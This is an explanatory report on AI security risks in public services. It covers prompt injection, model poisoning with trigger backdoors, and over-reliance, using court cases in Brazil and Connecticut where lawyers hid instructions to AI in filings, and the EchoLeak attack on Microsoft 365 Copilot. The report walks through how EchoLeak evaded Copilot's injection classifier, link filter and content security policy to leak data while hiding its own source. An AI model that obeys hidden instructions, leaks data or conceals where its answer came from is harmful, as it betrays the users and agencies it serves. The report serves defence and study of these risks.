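# Prompt injection, model poisoning and over-reliance as security risks for AI in public services

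## How an AI system in a public body can be manipulated

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system reads, and the system acts on them as if they came from its owner. Model poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the data or stored parameters that determine the system's behaviour. Over-reliance occurs when people check the system's output less than its error rate warrants. Public bodies are exposed to all three because they use AI to read documents from strangers, run it on models whose training data nobody has fully checked, and pass the output to busy staff.

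These systems run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. The text it starts with, called the prompt, combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents.

### How far public bodies have adopted these systems

*The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) comes from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers (CIOs), the officials who run state technology. In the summer of 2025 it asked 51 state and territory CIOs whether employees in their own organisations used generative AI tools in daily work, and 82% said yes, up from 53% a year before. This widely quoted figure counts CIOs, so it does not mean that 82% of state employees use AI every day. A CIO's organisation is also a technology department, where one would expect early adoption. Most of the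 uses the CIOs described were internal, such as summarising policy documents, legislation and contracts, but states had also begun to use chatbots to answer the public's questions about unemployment and other benefits.

Access has widened since then. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) reports that New York expanded AI Pro, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model, from a pilot with 1,200 people to a state workforce of more than 100,000. Staff in the pilot had used it to draft memos, summarise documents and process agency work. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 54% of 250 federal technology leaders and influencers said they used AI to automate document and data processing. Google, which sells such tools to agencies, released that survey.

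Public employees who have access to AI do not necessarily use it. Noveck's Arabic-language article on AI in US government offices, *تبنّي الذكاء الاصطناعي في الدوائر الحكومية الأميركية... عقبات وآفاق*, gives figures from InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains public employees, showing that 51% of those who took its introductory course had never tried generative AI. They had volunteered for a beginners' course, and Noveck warns that they do not represent the workforce. Among offices that fall between the technology departments and these beginners, use is probably very uneven, with some using AI on live casework and others hardly using it at all.

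Written rules have spread quickly too. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that the share of state CIOs with a framework for governing AI rose from 65% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. It also cites a separate survey of 33 states and territories, in which 97% of respondents said their state had AI policies or guidance, but only a little over half had the power to enforce them. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* covers 810 public-sector technology staff in the United States and Britain. Of these, 35% said their organisations were loosening security or compliance restrictions to give AI access to systems, while 44% said AI-related security incidents had risen over the past year. These figures are self-reported, and SolarWinds, which sells monitoring software, commissioned the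 survey.

### One application, from upload to decision

Suppose that a county benefits office uses an AI assistant to summarise applications. This example is hypothetical, but StateScoop describes a similar system in San José, California, that reviews contractors' submissions for missing information and drafts the reply.

An applicant uploads a claim form, a doctor's letter and some bank statements. Conversion software extracts all the text from each file, including any that a person reading on a screen would not see, such as white type on a white page or text in the file's hidden properties. The assistant also searches the office's guidance for the rules that apply to the claim and adds the relevant passages. This step is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software then joins everything into one prompt.

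| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | How an outsider could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: summarise the claim, list missing evidence | The developer | Only by breaking into the system |
| The request to summarise this particular file | The official | Only by taking over the official's account |
| Passages of guidance | The agency, or a website that the system searches | By planting a false page where the system looks |
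| The form and its attachments | The applicant, a doctor, a bank | By writing or altering them |

From this the model produces half a page of summary. An official reads it, perhaps opens the original files, and decides the claim.

Things can go wrong in the document, in the model and with the reader. Suppose an applicant hides a line in a doctor's letter instructing any AI system to report the medical evidence as complete, when the letter lacks the assessment that the rules require. The model's summary lists the evidence as complete and reads like every other summary that morning. The official, who has forty more to get through, approves the claim. No software has crashed and nobody has broken into the system. The extractor copied out the letter's text, the model generated a summary from it, and the official used that summary as the office intended.

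The failure can also start in the model. If someone corrupted the model before the office bought it, it can produce a false summary of an application that contains no hidden instruction. An official can counter either kind of attack by opening the application and noticing that the summary does not match it, which is why over-reliance counts as a security risk alongside flaws in the technology.

### Why the model does not separate instructions from data

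With older kinds of software, developers can very nearly ensure that the program treats a text like the doctor's letter only as material to process, never as a source of orders. They cannot do the same with LLMs. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security.

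Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless website builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL into a box meant for a surname and make the database run it, which may let them read or change everything the database holds.

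Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The command is already fixed when the text arrives, so the database treats the text only as a value, even if it looks exactly like SQL. David C argues that this solves the problem at its root, because a database does handle commands and values differently, and the parameterised query enforces that difference.

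An LLM has no such difference to keep to. Suppose that the developer's instructions occupy the first 200 tokens of a prompt and the doctor's letter the next 700. To produce the first word of its summary, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all those before it:

p(x₉₀₁ | x₁, x₂, …, x₉₀₀)

The right-hand side is a single sequence, and nothing in the expression marks x₁ to x₂₀₀ as instructions and the rest as material. The developer's instructions affect the output because training has made certain continuations likely after such text, and an instruction in the doctor's letter affects the output in the same way.

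Developers put markers around outside material to separate it from their own text, and the companies that make the models train them to give priority to the developer's text. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not make it. They can lower the chance that a prompt injection succeeds, whereas a parameterised query makes SQL injection impossible whatever the attacker types.

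How much this proves is open to argument. The post says it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully solved in the way that SQL injection can be, and it refers to *current* models. Nobody has shown that a future design could not carry instructions and data through separate channels. The history of SQL injection gives only limited grounds for optimism. It may have looked incurable for years, since by David C's account it peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery. But databases had a boundary to enforce, and the breaches continued because developers had not built their websites to use it. LLMs do not yet have an equivalent for developers to adopt, and an agency buying an assistant now has to buy one of the current kind.

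### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate powers and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Such a program is like a clerk in a records office who holds the key to the file room and fetches files for colleagues who leave notes on the desk. A visitor with no right to see any file can get one without the key by leaving a note that the clerk acts on.

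Clerks and ordinary software can guard against manipulation by checking whose authority is behind each request before acting on it. An LLM cannot do this reliably because everything it reads arrives as one run of text. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that operators should plan to reduce the risk and the damage, since they cannot expect to remove the weakness.

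The possible damage depends on what the system can do. The benefits assistant only writes summaries, so an attacker who controls its output can only produce a false summary. If the office later lets the assistant send email and update case records, it becomes an agent, an AI system that can act through tools. An applicant's hidden line might then make it send a letter in the agency's name or change another family's file. David C describes the worst case as whatever could follow from giving the attacker those tools directly, so he advises reducing the system's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing.

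### The main terms

The names for these attacks mostly record where the attacker gets in.

In *direct prompt injection*, the person using the system types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a visitor to a benefits chatbot might try to make it reveal its standing instructions, which could expose the safeguards they contain. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page that the system reads while working for someone else. The doctor's letter is an example. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, adds that attackers also embed instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that image-processing software is less well defended. The official who opens such a file has typed nothing unusual and has no reason to suspect an attack.

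*Model poisoning* means corrupting a model's behaviour through its training data, its fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) or its stored weights (the numbers that training produces). If a contractor fine-tunes the benefits assistant on several thousand past summaries, and someone slips in a batch that consistently plays down evidence from one clinic, the finished assistant may do the same on new claims. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. For example, the assistant might summarise applications accurately unless they contain a certain odd phrase, in which case it reports them as fully documented. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, because a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it.

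In *retrieval poisoning*, the attacker plants a false or hostile document where the system looks things up, without altering the model itself. If a forged page of guidance gives the wrong income limit, for instance, the model summarises claims against that limit. Attackers can combine injection with retrieval poisoning. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises a report in which the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warns that injected instructions can remain in databases, cloud storage and inboxes, and so affect later sessions and other applications.

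The remaining two terms describe the reader. *Over-reliance* is accepting an AI output with less checking than its real error rate calls for. An official who knows that one summary in twenty omits something important but still never opens the attachments is over-relying. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. An official shows this bias by opening the payslip, seeing a higher income than the summary gives, and still going with the summary. More time for checking might help the first official but would do less for the second, who has already looked at the payslip.

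### Attack and ordinary error

LLMs also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The assistant may misread a figure on a poor scan, leave out a dependent child, or state a rule that does not exist. On the official's screen, a summary with one of these errors looks the same as one that an attacker has manipulated.

An agency deciding how far to trust an AI assistant can run it on a thousand old applications and count the mistakes. This gives a fair estimate of its ordinary error rate but is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker writes an application to make the assistant fail and can keep changing it and trying again until it does. An assistant that gets 99 in 100 honest applications right could still get such an application wrong every time.

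It is not always easy to tell from a file whether someone meant to manipulate the system. An honest hospital letter may ask its reader to disregard an earlier letter, and a model could wrongly apply that request to another part of the claim. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here there is no attacker. After either an error or an attack, the agency should correct the case and look for others like it, but after an attack it also needs to keep the original file, find out who sent it, and look for more from the same source.

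### What is particular to public services

Private firms run the same models and have the same weakness, but a benefits office differs first in what it has to read. A company can ignore email from unknown senders or decline a customer. The office must consider what claimants send it, including letters from doctors, landlords and employers it has never dealt with, so it cannot block strangers, which would be the simplest way to keep hostile text out. Keeping the assistant off the public website does not help much, since *AI Insights* points out that internal systems are vulnerable too. In the benefits example, only officials use the assistant, but the text it reads still comes from outside.

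The data a public body holds are also different, because people give it their medical history, income and family circumstances when the law requires it or when they cannot get support otherwise, and they cannot go to a competitor if they distrust its software. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), based on a survey of state information security chiefs, notes that US states share data and systems with counties, cities and public colleges, so a weakness in one network can expose personal information held in others.

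The risk also depends on what the output is used to decide. Mondaq's advisory article *AI In Government* contrasts a tool that helps an employee find an approved policy with one that influences eligibility for a public benefit. An employee who gets the wrong policy will often notice, but a claimant whose summary left out the crucial letter sees only a refusal and may not know that a summary existed. A false summary in the claimant's favour is even harder to discover, because the one person who knows about it has no reason to complain.

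High volume makes these problems worse. A dishonest letter that deceives one caseworker may not deceive the next, but when every caseworker in an office relies on the same model, a document that deceives it once will probably work again for anyone who gets a copy. Volume also makes checking harder. In an office that receives 5,000 applications a week, spending five extra minutes on each to open the original files would take about 417 hours, or eleven people working full time, and the office very likely bought the assistant to save those hours.

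## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Courts have to read what the parties file, and some now use AI to help. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a petition. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin calls the judgment Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection in a filing. In August a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for the same tactic, although his court did not use AI to read filings.

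### The Parauapebas case

The dispute was routine. A worker said he had spent three years in a job his employer never registered, and he claimed R$842,500.87 for overtime, holiday pay and other entitlements. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* reports that the employer filed no response and did not come to the hearing.

The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings (Marques, *Prompt injection*). The Regional Labour Court of the 4th Region (TRT-4), in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, developed it, and the national council for the labour courts later extended it to the rest of the country.

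The AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces in English TRT-4's account of running the petition through Galileu. The tool detected passages instructing AI systems to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command they received. It showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details and excluded the hidden passages from the text it then processed. It did not characterise the lawyers' conduct or propose how the court should respond. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, examined the passages himself before taking any step.

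The lawyers had set the text in white type on a white page, so people could not read it until someone changed the font colour. Lerer writes that a court clerk discovered the text this way, whereas TRT-4 credits the alert. Both accounts can be true if the clerk changed the colour after the alert appeared, which is the order Zeller gives in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*.

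Santos Junior held that the two lawyers had committed an act against the dignity of justice, an offence in Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure that resembles contempt of court. He fined them 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and reported them to the bar association and the regional court's disciplinary office. He did not fine the client because, in Lerer's summary, drafting a petition is the lawyer's job, and a worker suing his employer could hardly have known that the court used AI, let alone how to manipulate it.

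The client also won part of his case, since the judge recognised the employment relationship and awarded some of the sums claimed. This outcome doesn't show what the hidden instruction could have achieved, because the employer had put up no defence for it to weaken and, according to TRT-4, the tool never processed it.

Galileu's success is harder to judge because the account of it comes from the court that built the tool. TRT-4's technology office wrote the statement and uses the case to recommend that court staff choose institutional tools over others. The statement gives no figures for how many hidden instructions Galileu misses or how often it raises a false alarm. White text is also probably one of the easier tricks to catch, because a file normally records the colour and size of its text and ordinary software can check them. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de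 litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note that the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts issued a week before the judgment, lists other hiding places, including file properties, image captions and zero-width characters, where a check on font colour would find nothing.

### Whose AI the text addressed

The hidden instruction's wording fits an AI tool used by the employer's lawyer better than the court's AI, which most commentary describes as the target. In Brazilian procedure, contesting a petition means filing the *contestação*, the defendant's answer to the claim. Both this and disputing the other side's documents are tasks for the parties, not the judge. The employer's lawyer was therefore the person most likely to ask an AI tool to contest the petition, perhaps by uploading it to a chatbot and requesting a first draft of the defence. If the instruction worked, the draft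 would be thin and would leave the worker's documents undisputed.

The judge wrote, in the translation that Zeller quotes, that the lawyers were aiming at "any AI system used by the opposing party or by the court itself", to obtain either a superficial response or a biased draft judgment. The second aim is less natural given the wording but still plausible, because a model drafting a judgment might respond to an instruction written for a defence lawyer's tool, for example by treating the worker's documents as if nobody could question them. Newton Ramos Neto, Wendelson Pessoa and Dennys Albino discuss the judgment in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a volume of papers from a Brazilian law conference. They argue that such a text does not need a particular addressee, because it relies on the probability that some automated system will process it at some stage of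 the case.

A court can screen the files that go into its own AI tool, but it cannot screen what opposing lawyers upload to theirs. A defendant whose lawyer relied on a draft manipulated by hidden instructions would see only a poor defence, and would probably blame the lawyer. Public bodies are exposed to this risk even where the courts use no AI, because they are often defendants. When someone sues a city over a housing decision, the city's legal office has to read the claimant's filings, just as a private firm would.

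Hidden text can also cause more harm than a weak draft. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes a test from December 2025 in which researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document, disguised as a quotation from a witness. They then asked Vincent, the AI assistant on the legal platform vLex, to extract the document's quotations. Its answer made a fake login page appear over the chat window, which would have sent anything a user typed there to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The article concludes that the danger depends on what the software can do and on whether anything inspects the document before the model reads it.

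### Whether a judge may fine the lawyers

Brazil has no rule specific to hidden instructions, so Santos Junior had to apply general ones. His decision to fine the lawyers directly is open to dispute, because the Code of Civil Procedure exempts lawyers from fines for acts against the dignity of justice. Under the code, a judge who thinks a lawyer has committed such an act must notify the bar, which handles discipline. The exemption protects lawyers who argue fiercely against a judge's decisions from retaliation by that judge.

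Santos Junior reasoned from this purpose that the exemption did not apply. It covers lawyers while they are representing a client, even badly or aggressively, but planting a concealed command in a filing is not part of that representation. He also held that the offence was complete once the petition containing the command was filed, so the court did not have to show that the command had affected anything.

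Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino report an objection by three other Brazilian legal writers. Nunes, Pereira and Chalfun argue that Brazilian law deliberately separates penalties for parties from penalties for lawyers, and that an exception even for conduct this serious would make that protection dangerously flexible. Ramos Neto and his co-authors agree with the judge on the facts of this case but share some of the worry, because a judge who can classify misconduct as outside a lawyer's role could do the same to a lawyer who is merely troublesome. They would prefer a specific offence and a national procedure for revealing hidden text, preserving the file and letting both sides challenge the technical findings.

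The Minas Gerais note argues that existing law is enough. The options it lists are penalties for bad-faith litigation, the fine that Santos Junior used and, in the most serious cases, prosecution for procedural fraud. It says that a judge must warn the party before imposing the fine, and it suggests that, before imposing any penalty, the judge ask whether the filing contains a hidden prompt.

Some of its practical advice is less careful. CIJMG offers judges a defensive prompt to add to their own instructions, which tells the AI to disregard and report any commands in the parties' documents. It also tells the AI to draft a section condemning the party and setting the fine at the legal maximum, although CIJMG insists elsewhere in the note that judges must never delegate the weighing of facts or the merits of a case to the tool. A filing that innocently quotes a hidden instruction, such as an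 appeal in a case like Parauapebas, could lead the AI to draft a penalty against the person who filed it. Galileu's alert, as TRT-4 describes it, leaves the judge to assess the hidden text and decide on any penalty.

### Later cases in Brazil

More cases followed within weeks. In June 2026 the bar association in the western state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation over hidden commands in a petition. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the association's leadership acted on its own initiative, before the court's formal notice arrived, because of the public attention and the seriousness of what the judge had described. The association's council still had to confirm the suspension. The bar stopped this lawyer from practising before the investigation was finished, whereas in Parauapebas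 the judge imposed a fine and left professional discipline to the bar.

In July the regional labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer from Salvador for a hidden prompt aimed at Galileu. The tool detected this one too, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), a machine-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor. The entry mentions fines and a further investigation into breaches of legal and ethical duties.

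Courts elsewhere in Brazil were also preparing for such cases. In July, the state court in Acre adopted both the Minas Gerais note and a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection in legal work (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026). A technical note from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, describes the risk as no longer merely hypothetical (CNJ, 2026).

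### Connecticut: a hidden instruction with no AI to read it

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination (*Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*). On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to respond properly. The motion contained tiny white text instructing any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and to treat an earlier ruling by the court clerk as an error that needed correcting. The text was in three-point type according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* and four-point according to Mondaq.

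Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the case on paper. White type is invisible on a printed page but still takes up room. No software had raised an alert, but the gap made him look further.

Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him specifically about concealing text, but on the morning of the hearing Elliott filed another document with hidden text, this time a joking greeting and a link to a YouTube video. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length, including Elliott's defence. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, because some orders consisted of the single word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said the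 later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe him, and wrote that Elliott could have addressed any AI in plain, visible words if he had wanted to.

Litigants in other cases may sincerely suspect that nobody read their filings before denying them, and courts that use AI will probably hear this complaint more often. But a hidden command to rule in the writer's favour is a poor way to test that suspicion. An audit needs only a marker to show whether a machine processed the text, while Elliott's instruction would have changed the result if it had worked.

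Spader ruled on 6 August. Connecticut had adopted a court rule on AI that June, but it was aimed at invented case citations and requires people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it. The rule did not cover Elliott's manipulation of the input to somebody else's tool. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, and cited a Brazilian prompt injection decision in support. He compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

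Spader took away Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. He called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and it left Elliott free to pursue his case and to use AI in preparing it. Paper filing also prevents this method of attack, because white text disappears in print and a later scan cannot recover it.

The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling, but Spader, like Santos Junior, punished the attempt. Spader wrote that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision and AI features in Westlaw, a legal research service, to check his authorities. He was already giving outside documents to a language model, and was protected here only because he kept the parties' filings away from it. The Mondaq article warns that this protection will last only until the state's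 courts adopt AI for filings. Elliott's opponents did not have this protection, because the court's practice did not govern what tools their lawyers used.

### Whether a successful injection proves that nobody checked

Courts can sanction only the injections that somebody notices. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino argue that unnoticed injections are more serious, and that the court is at fault for them as well as the lawyer. Their argument starts from Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which governs AI in Brazil's courts and allows it only as an aid. The judge must interpret, verify and critically review the AI's output, and remains fully responsible for the decision.

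Ramos Neto and his co-authors treat a successful injection as proof of failed supervision. If a court's tool follows an instruction hidden in a petition and the slanted draft passes into the judgment, they argue, nobody carried out the review that the resolution requires. A critical reviewer would have compared the draft with the file and found the slant. They add that without real review, the integrity of the process depends on the attacker's incompetence.

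This describes crude manipulation well. If a draft judgment says that the defendant submitted no evidence when the file contains forty pages of it, anyone who opens the file will notice, so the error can reach a signed judgment only if nobody looked. The Minas Gerais note relies on the same reasoning when it claims that critical reading and full validation of the AI's text will neutralise any injection that gets past the technical filters.

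A subtler slant is a harder case for both claims. In a hypothetical dispute over unpaid overtime, the worker's witness contradicts the employer's time records. A manipulated summary might give the witness four detailed sentences and the time records half of one, without stating anything false. A clerk who checked each sentence against the file would find no errors. To notice the skewed emphasis and omissions, the clerk would have to read the whole file and decide independently what mattered. Even then, the clerk might attribute the imbalance to an ordinary flaw in the tool, or agree with it.

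Whether the argument holds therefore depends on what counts as review. If review means redoing the work from the original documents, a successful injection is strong evidence that no one did it, but a tool that requires such review saves the court very little time. If review means checking the output for errors, a subtle injection can succeed even when the reviewer does everything asked of them.

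A successful injection would prove neglect only if careful readers never missed one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 slanted summaries reach judges' offices. Careful readers check 80 of them and miss the slant one time in five. Nobody checks the other 20, so the slant always gets through. Then 36 injections succeed, and 16 of those, or 44%, got past a careful reader. Legal argument cannot establish how often careful readers miss injections, which has to be measured in experiments on human reviewers.

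The three authors leave some room for this in their conclusion, where they write that under critical supervision the injection would have lost its effect "at least partially", which allows that some of the effect might survive. They also compare the judge's position to *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to use a risk score from a proprietary program whose workings neither the defence nor the judges could inspect. On their account, a judge with a contaminated draft likewise relies on an output whose origin he cannot audit. But his failure to notice a problem is weaker evidence of carelessness the less he can find out about how the draft was produced.

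Their argument works better as a rule about responsibility than as a rule of evidence. If a hidden instruction is discovered after judgment and the draft followed it, the court should have to show what review it carried out, because the losing party cannot find out. The authors point out that parties usually do not know which AI tool a court uses, at what stage or with what instructions. Requiring the court to produce its records would place the burden on the institution that holds them, without presuming that the judge was careless.

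### Why the known cases cannot give a success rate

The hidden text in the Parauapebas, Bahia and Connecticut cases is known only because a person or software caught it. A petition whose hidden instruction worked and went unnoticed would look like any other petition in the archive. The number of sanctions therefore doesn't show how many attempts were made. If courts punished five people in a year, there might have been five attempts, all of them caught, or five hundred, of which 495 went unnoticed.

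An attempt that nobody notices may also fail. The instruction may never reach an AI system, as in Connecticut, or the model may not follow it. Estimating how often the attack succeeds would require knowing how many filings contain hidden instructions, how many of those an AI tool reads and how often the instructions change its output. The published cases do not provide any of these figures. They also probably over-represent clumsy methods such as white type, which a reader can spot from a gap on a printed page or by a simple check of the font colour.

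Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino call for quantitative studies of filed documents, which the courts are best placed to support. A court could search its archive for concealed text, then run its AI tool on each affected filing several times with the text and several times without it. Consistent differences between the two sets of drafts would show what the hidden instruction had changed. The search would still miss instructions written in ordinary visible type in the middle of a long attachment, where people seldom read.

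## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant leak data

The people who hid text in court filings wanted to change what an AI system wrote, but injected instructions can also make a system reveal what it has read. On 11 June 2025 Aim Security, an AI security start-up, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Anyone able to email an employee could have used it to steal data from that employee's messages and files.

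Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. When an employee asks it something, it retrieves material from their mailbox, files and Teams chats, and from the organisation's internal SharePoint sites.

Ordinary government offices were using Copilot before anyone reported EchoLeak. The UK's Government Digital Service gave Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. Earlier that year, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial with more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. These official figures cover only the trials, so they don't show how many officials use Copilot now. An official's Copilot can search whatever that official can open, which in a benefits office might include medical letters and the income records of thousands of families.

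### How the data got out

The fullest account comes from Aim's own research team. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes several safeguards that failed one after another.

The first failure was in retrieval. Only employees can use an organisation's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searched outside mail together with internal documents. Retrieval systems usually split long texts into passages and pick those closest in meaning to the question. The researchers wrote one long email covering many routine office subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. This was enough in their demonstration, even though they did not know how Copilot's search worked internally.

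Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to detect and block injected instructions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that the classifier would have flagged a crude command addressed to Copilot. Aim's email did not mention AI and read like a request to its recipient. Office workers send such requests all day, so a classifier that blocked them all would also block much real work.

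The model then combined the email with internal data. Copilot broke no access rule in the usual sense, because it opened only files that the employee was entitled to open, and only after the employee had asked a question. The rules checked whether the employee could open a file, but not whether the email giving the model instructions should have access to it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, in this case with an assistant that had access to a whole mailbox.

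The researchers used an image to get the data out of the organisation. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's web address, including anything added to the end, to the server that holds the image. The email's instructions made Copilot add sensitive information to such an address and put the image in its answer. The browser would then send the information when it requested the image, without anyone clicking.

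Microsoft had two barriers against this. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but the researchers found ways of writing a link that it missed. The other was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material for a page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch other addresses on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

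Finally, the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen something like a broken image, with no sign that an outside message had influenced the answer.

Aim accurately describes EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack, since the employee did not have to open the email or click anything in it. But the attack worked only if the employee later asked Copilot something that brought the email up. Ordinary questions could do this, so employees who used Copilot every day were at risk.

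It is debatable how new the attack was. Ravia calls it the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions fit, because Ravia acknowledges that earlier attacks had stolen data but says they either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or could take only very restricted kinds of data.

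### What is known about its use

Aim built a working demonstration, and Microsoft accepted the finding. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records list the attack as needing no account and no action from the user. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their study explains the steps of the attack but does not independently confirm them.

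Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side", partly because the problem was new and took time to explain to the right teams. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

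Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. An agency could have switched Copilot off, but until June no public warning gave it a reason to.

Nobody has reported that a criminal or a foreign state used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory lists it as not exploited, the company told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before customers were affected, and Aim knew of no victims. This evidence rests mainly on Microsoft's word, though Microsoft is best placed to know because the requests would have passed through its Teams service. A customer looking for signs of theft would have found little more than a broken image.

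### The three conditions for a leak

Willison uses EchoLeak to illustrate what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. A system with all three is open to this kind of theft, and removing any one of them stops it.

Suppose the county benefits office from the earlier example lets its assistant search case files, read email from the public and display images from the web. If the office removes access to the case files and leaves only published guidance, a hostile email can still direct the assistant, but the attacker gets only pages already on the county's website. If the office instead excludes outside email and all other text that outsiders can write or alter, the attacker has nowhere to put the instructions. If it blocks every route for sending data out, the assistant may still gather the most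 sensitive details of a case in an answer, but only the official who asked will see it.

Removing any of the three elements makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest searching only internal sources by default and adding outside ones when the user explicitly asks. That would probably work for a software company, but staff in a benefits office compare outside documents with their own records all day, so they would constantly be asking for outside sources. The data security firm Rubrik found another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft repaired in April 2026. At a briefing covered by Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, Rubrik's Ori Lahav said that the three elements that make an assistant useful are the ones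 that create the risk.

It can also be hard to tell whether a condition has gone. An agency that lets its assistant read only documents its own staff produced may still expose it to hostile text, as a flaw in Copilot for Word shows. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a demonstration by the researcher Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in an outside document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions, still hidden, into the report. When Måløy used that report as the only source for the next one, the same thing happened again. By then the instructions were in an internal file with an employee's name on it, so a rule that trusted internal files would have let them through.

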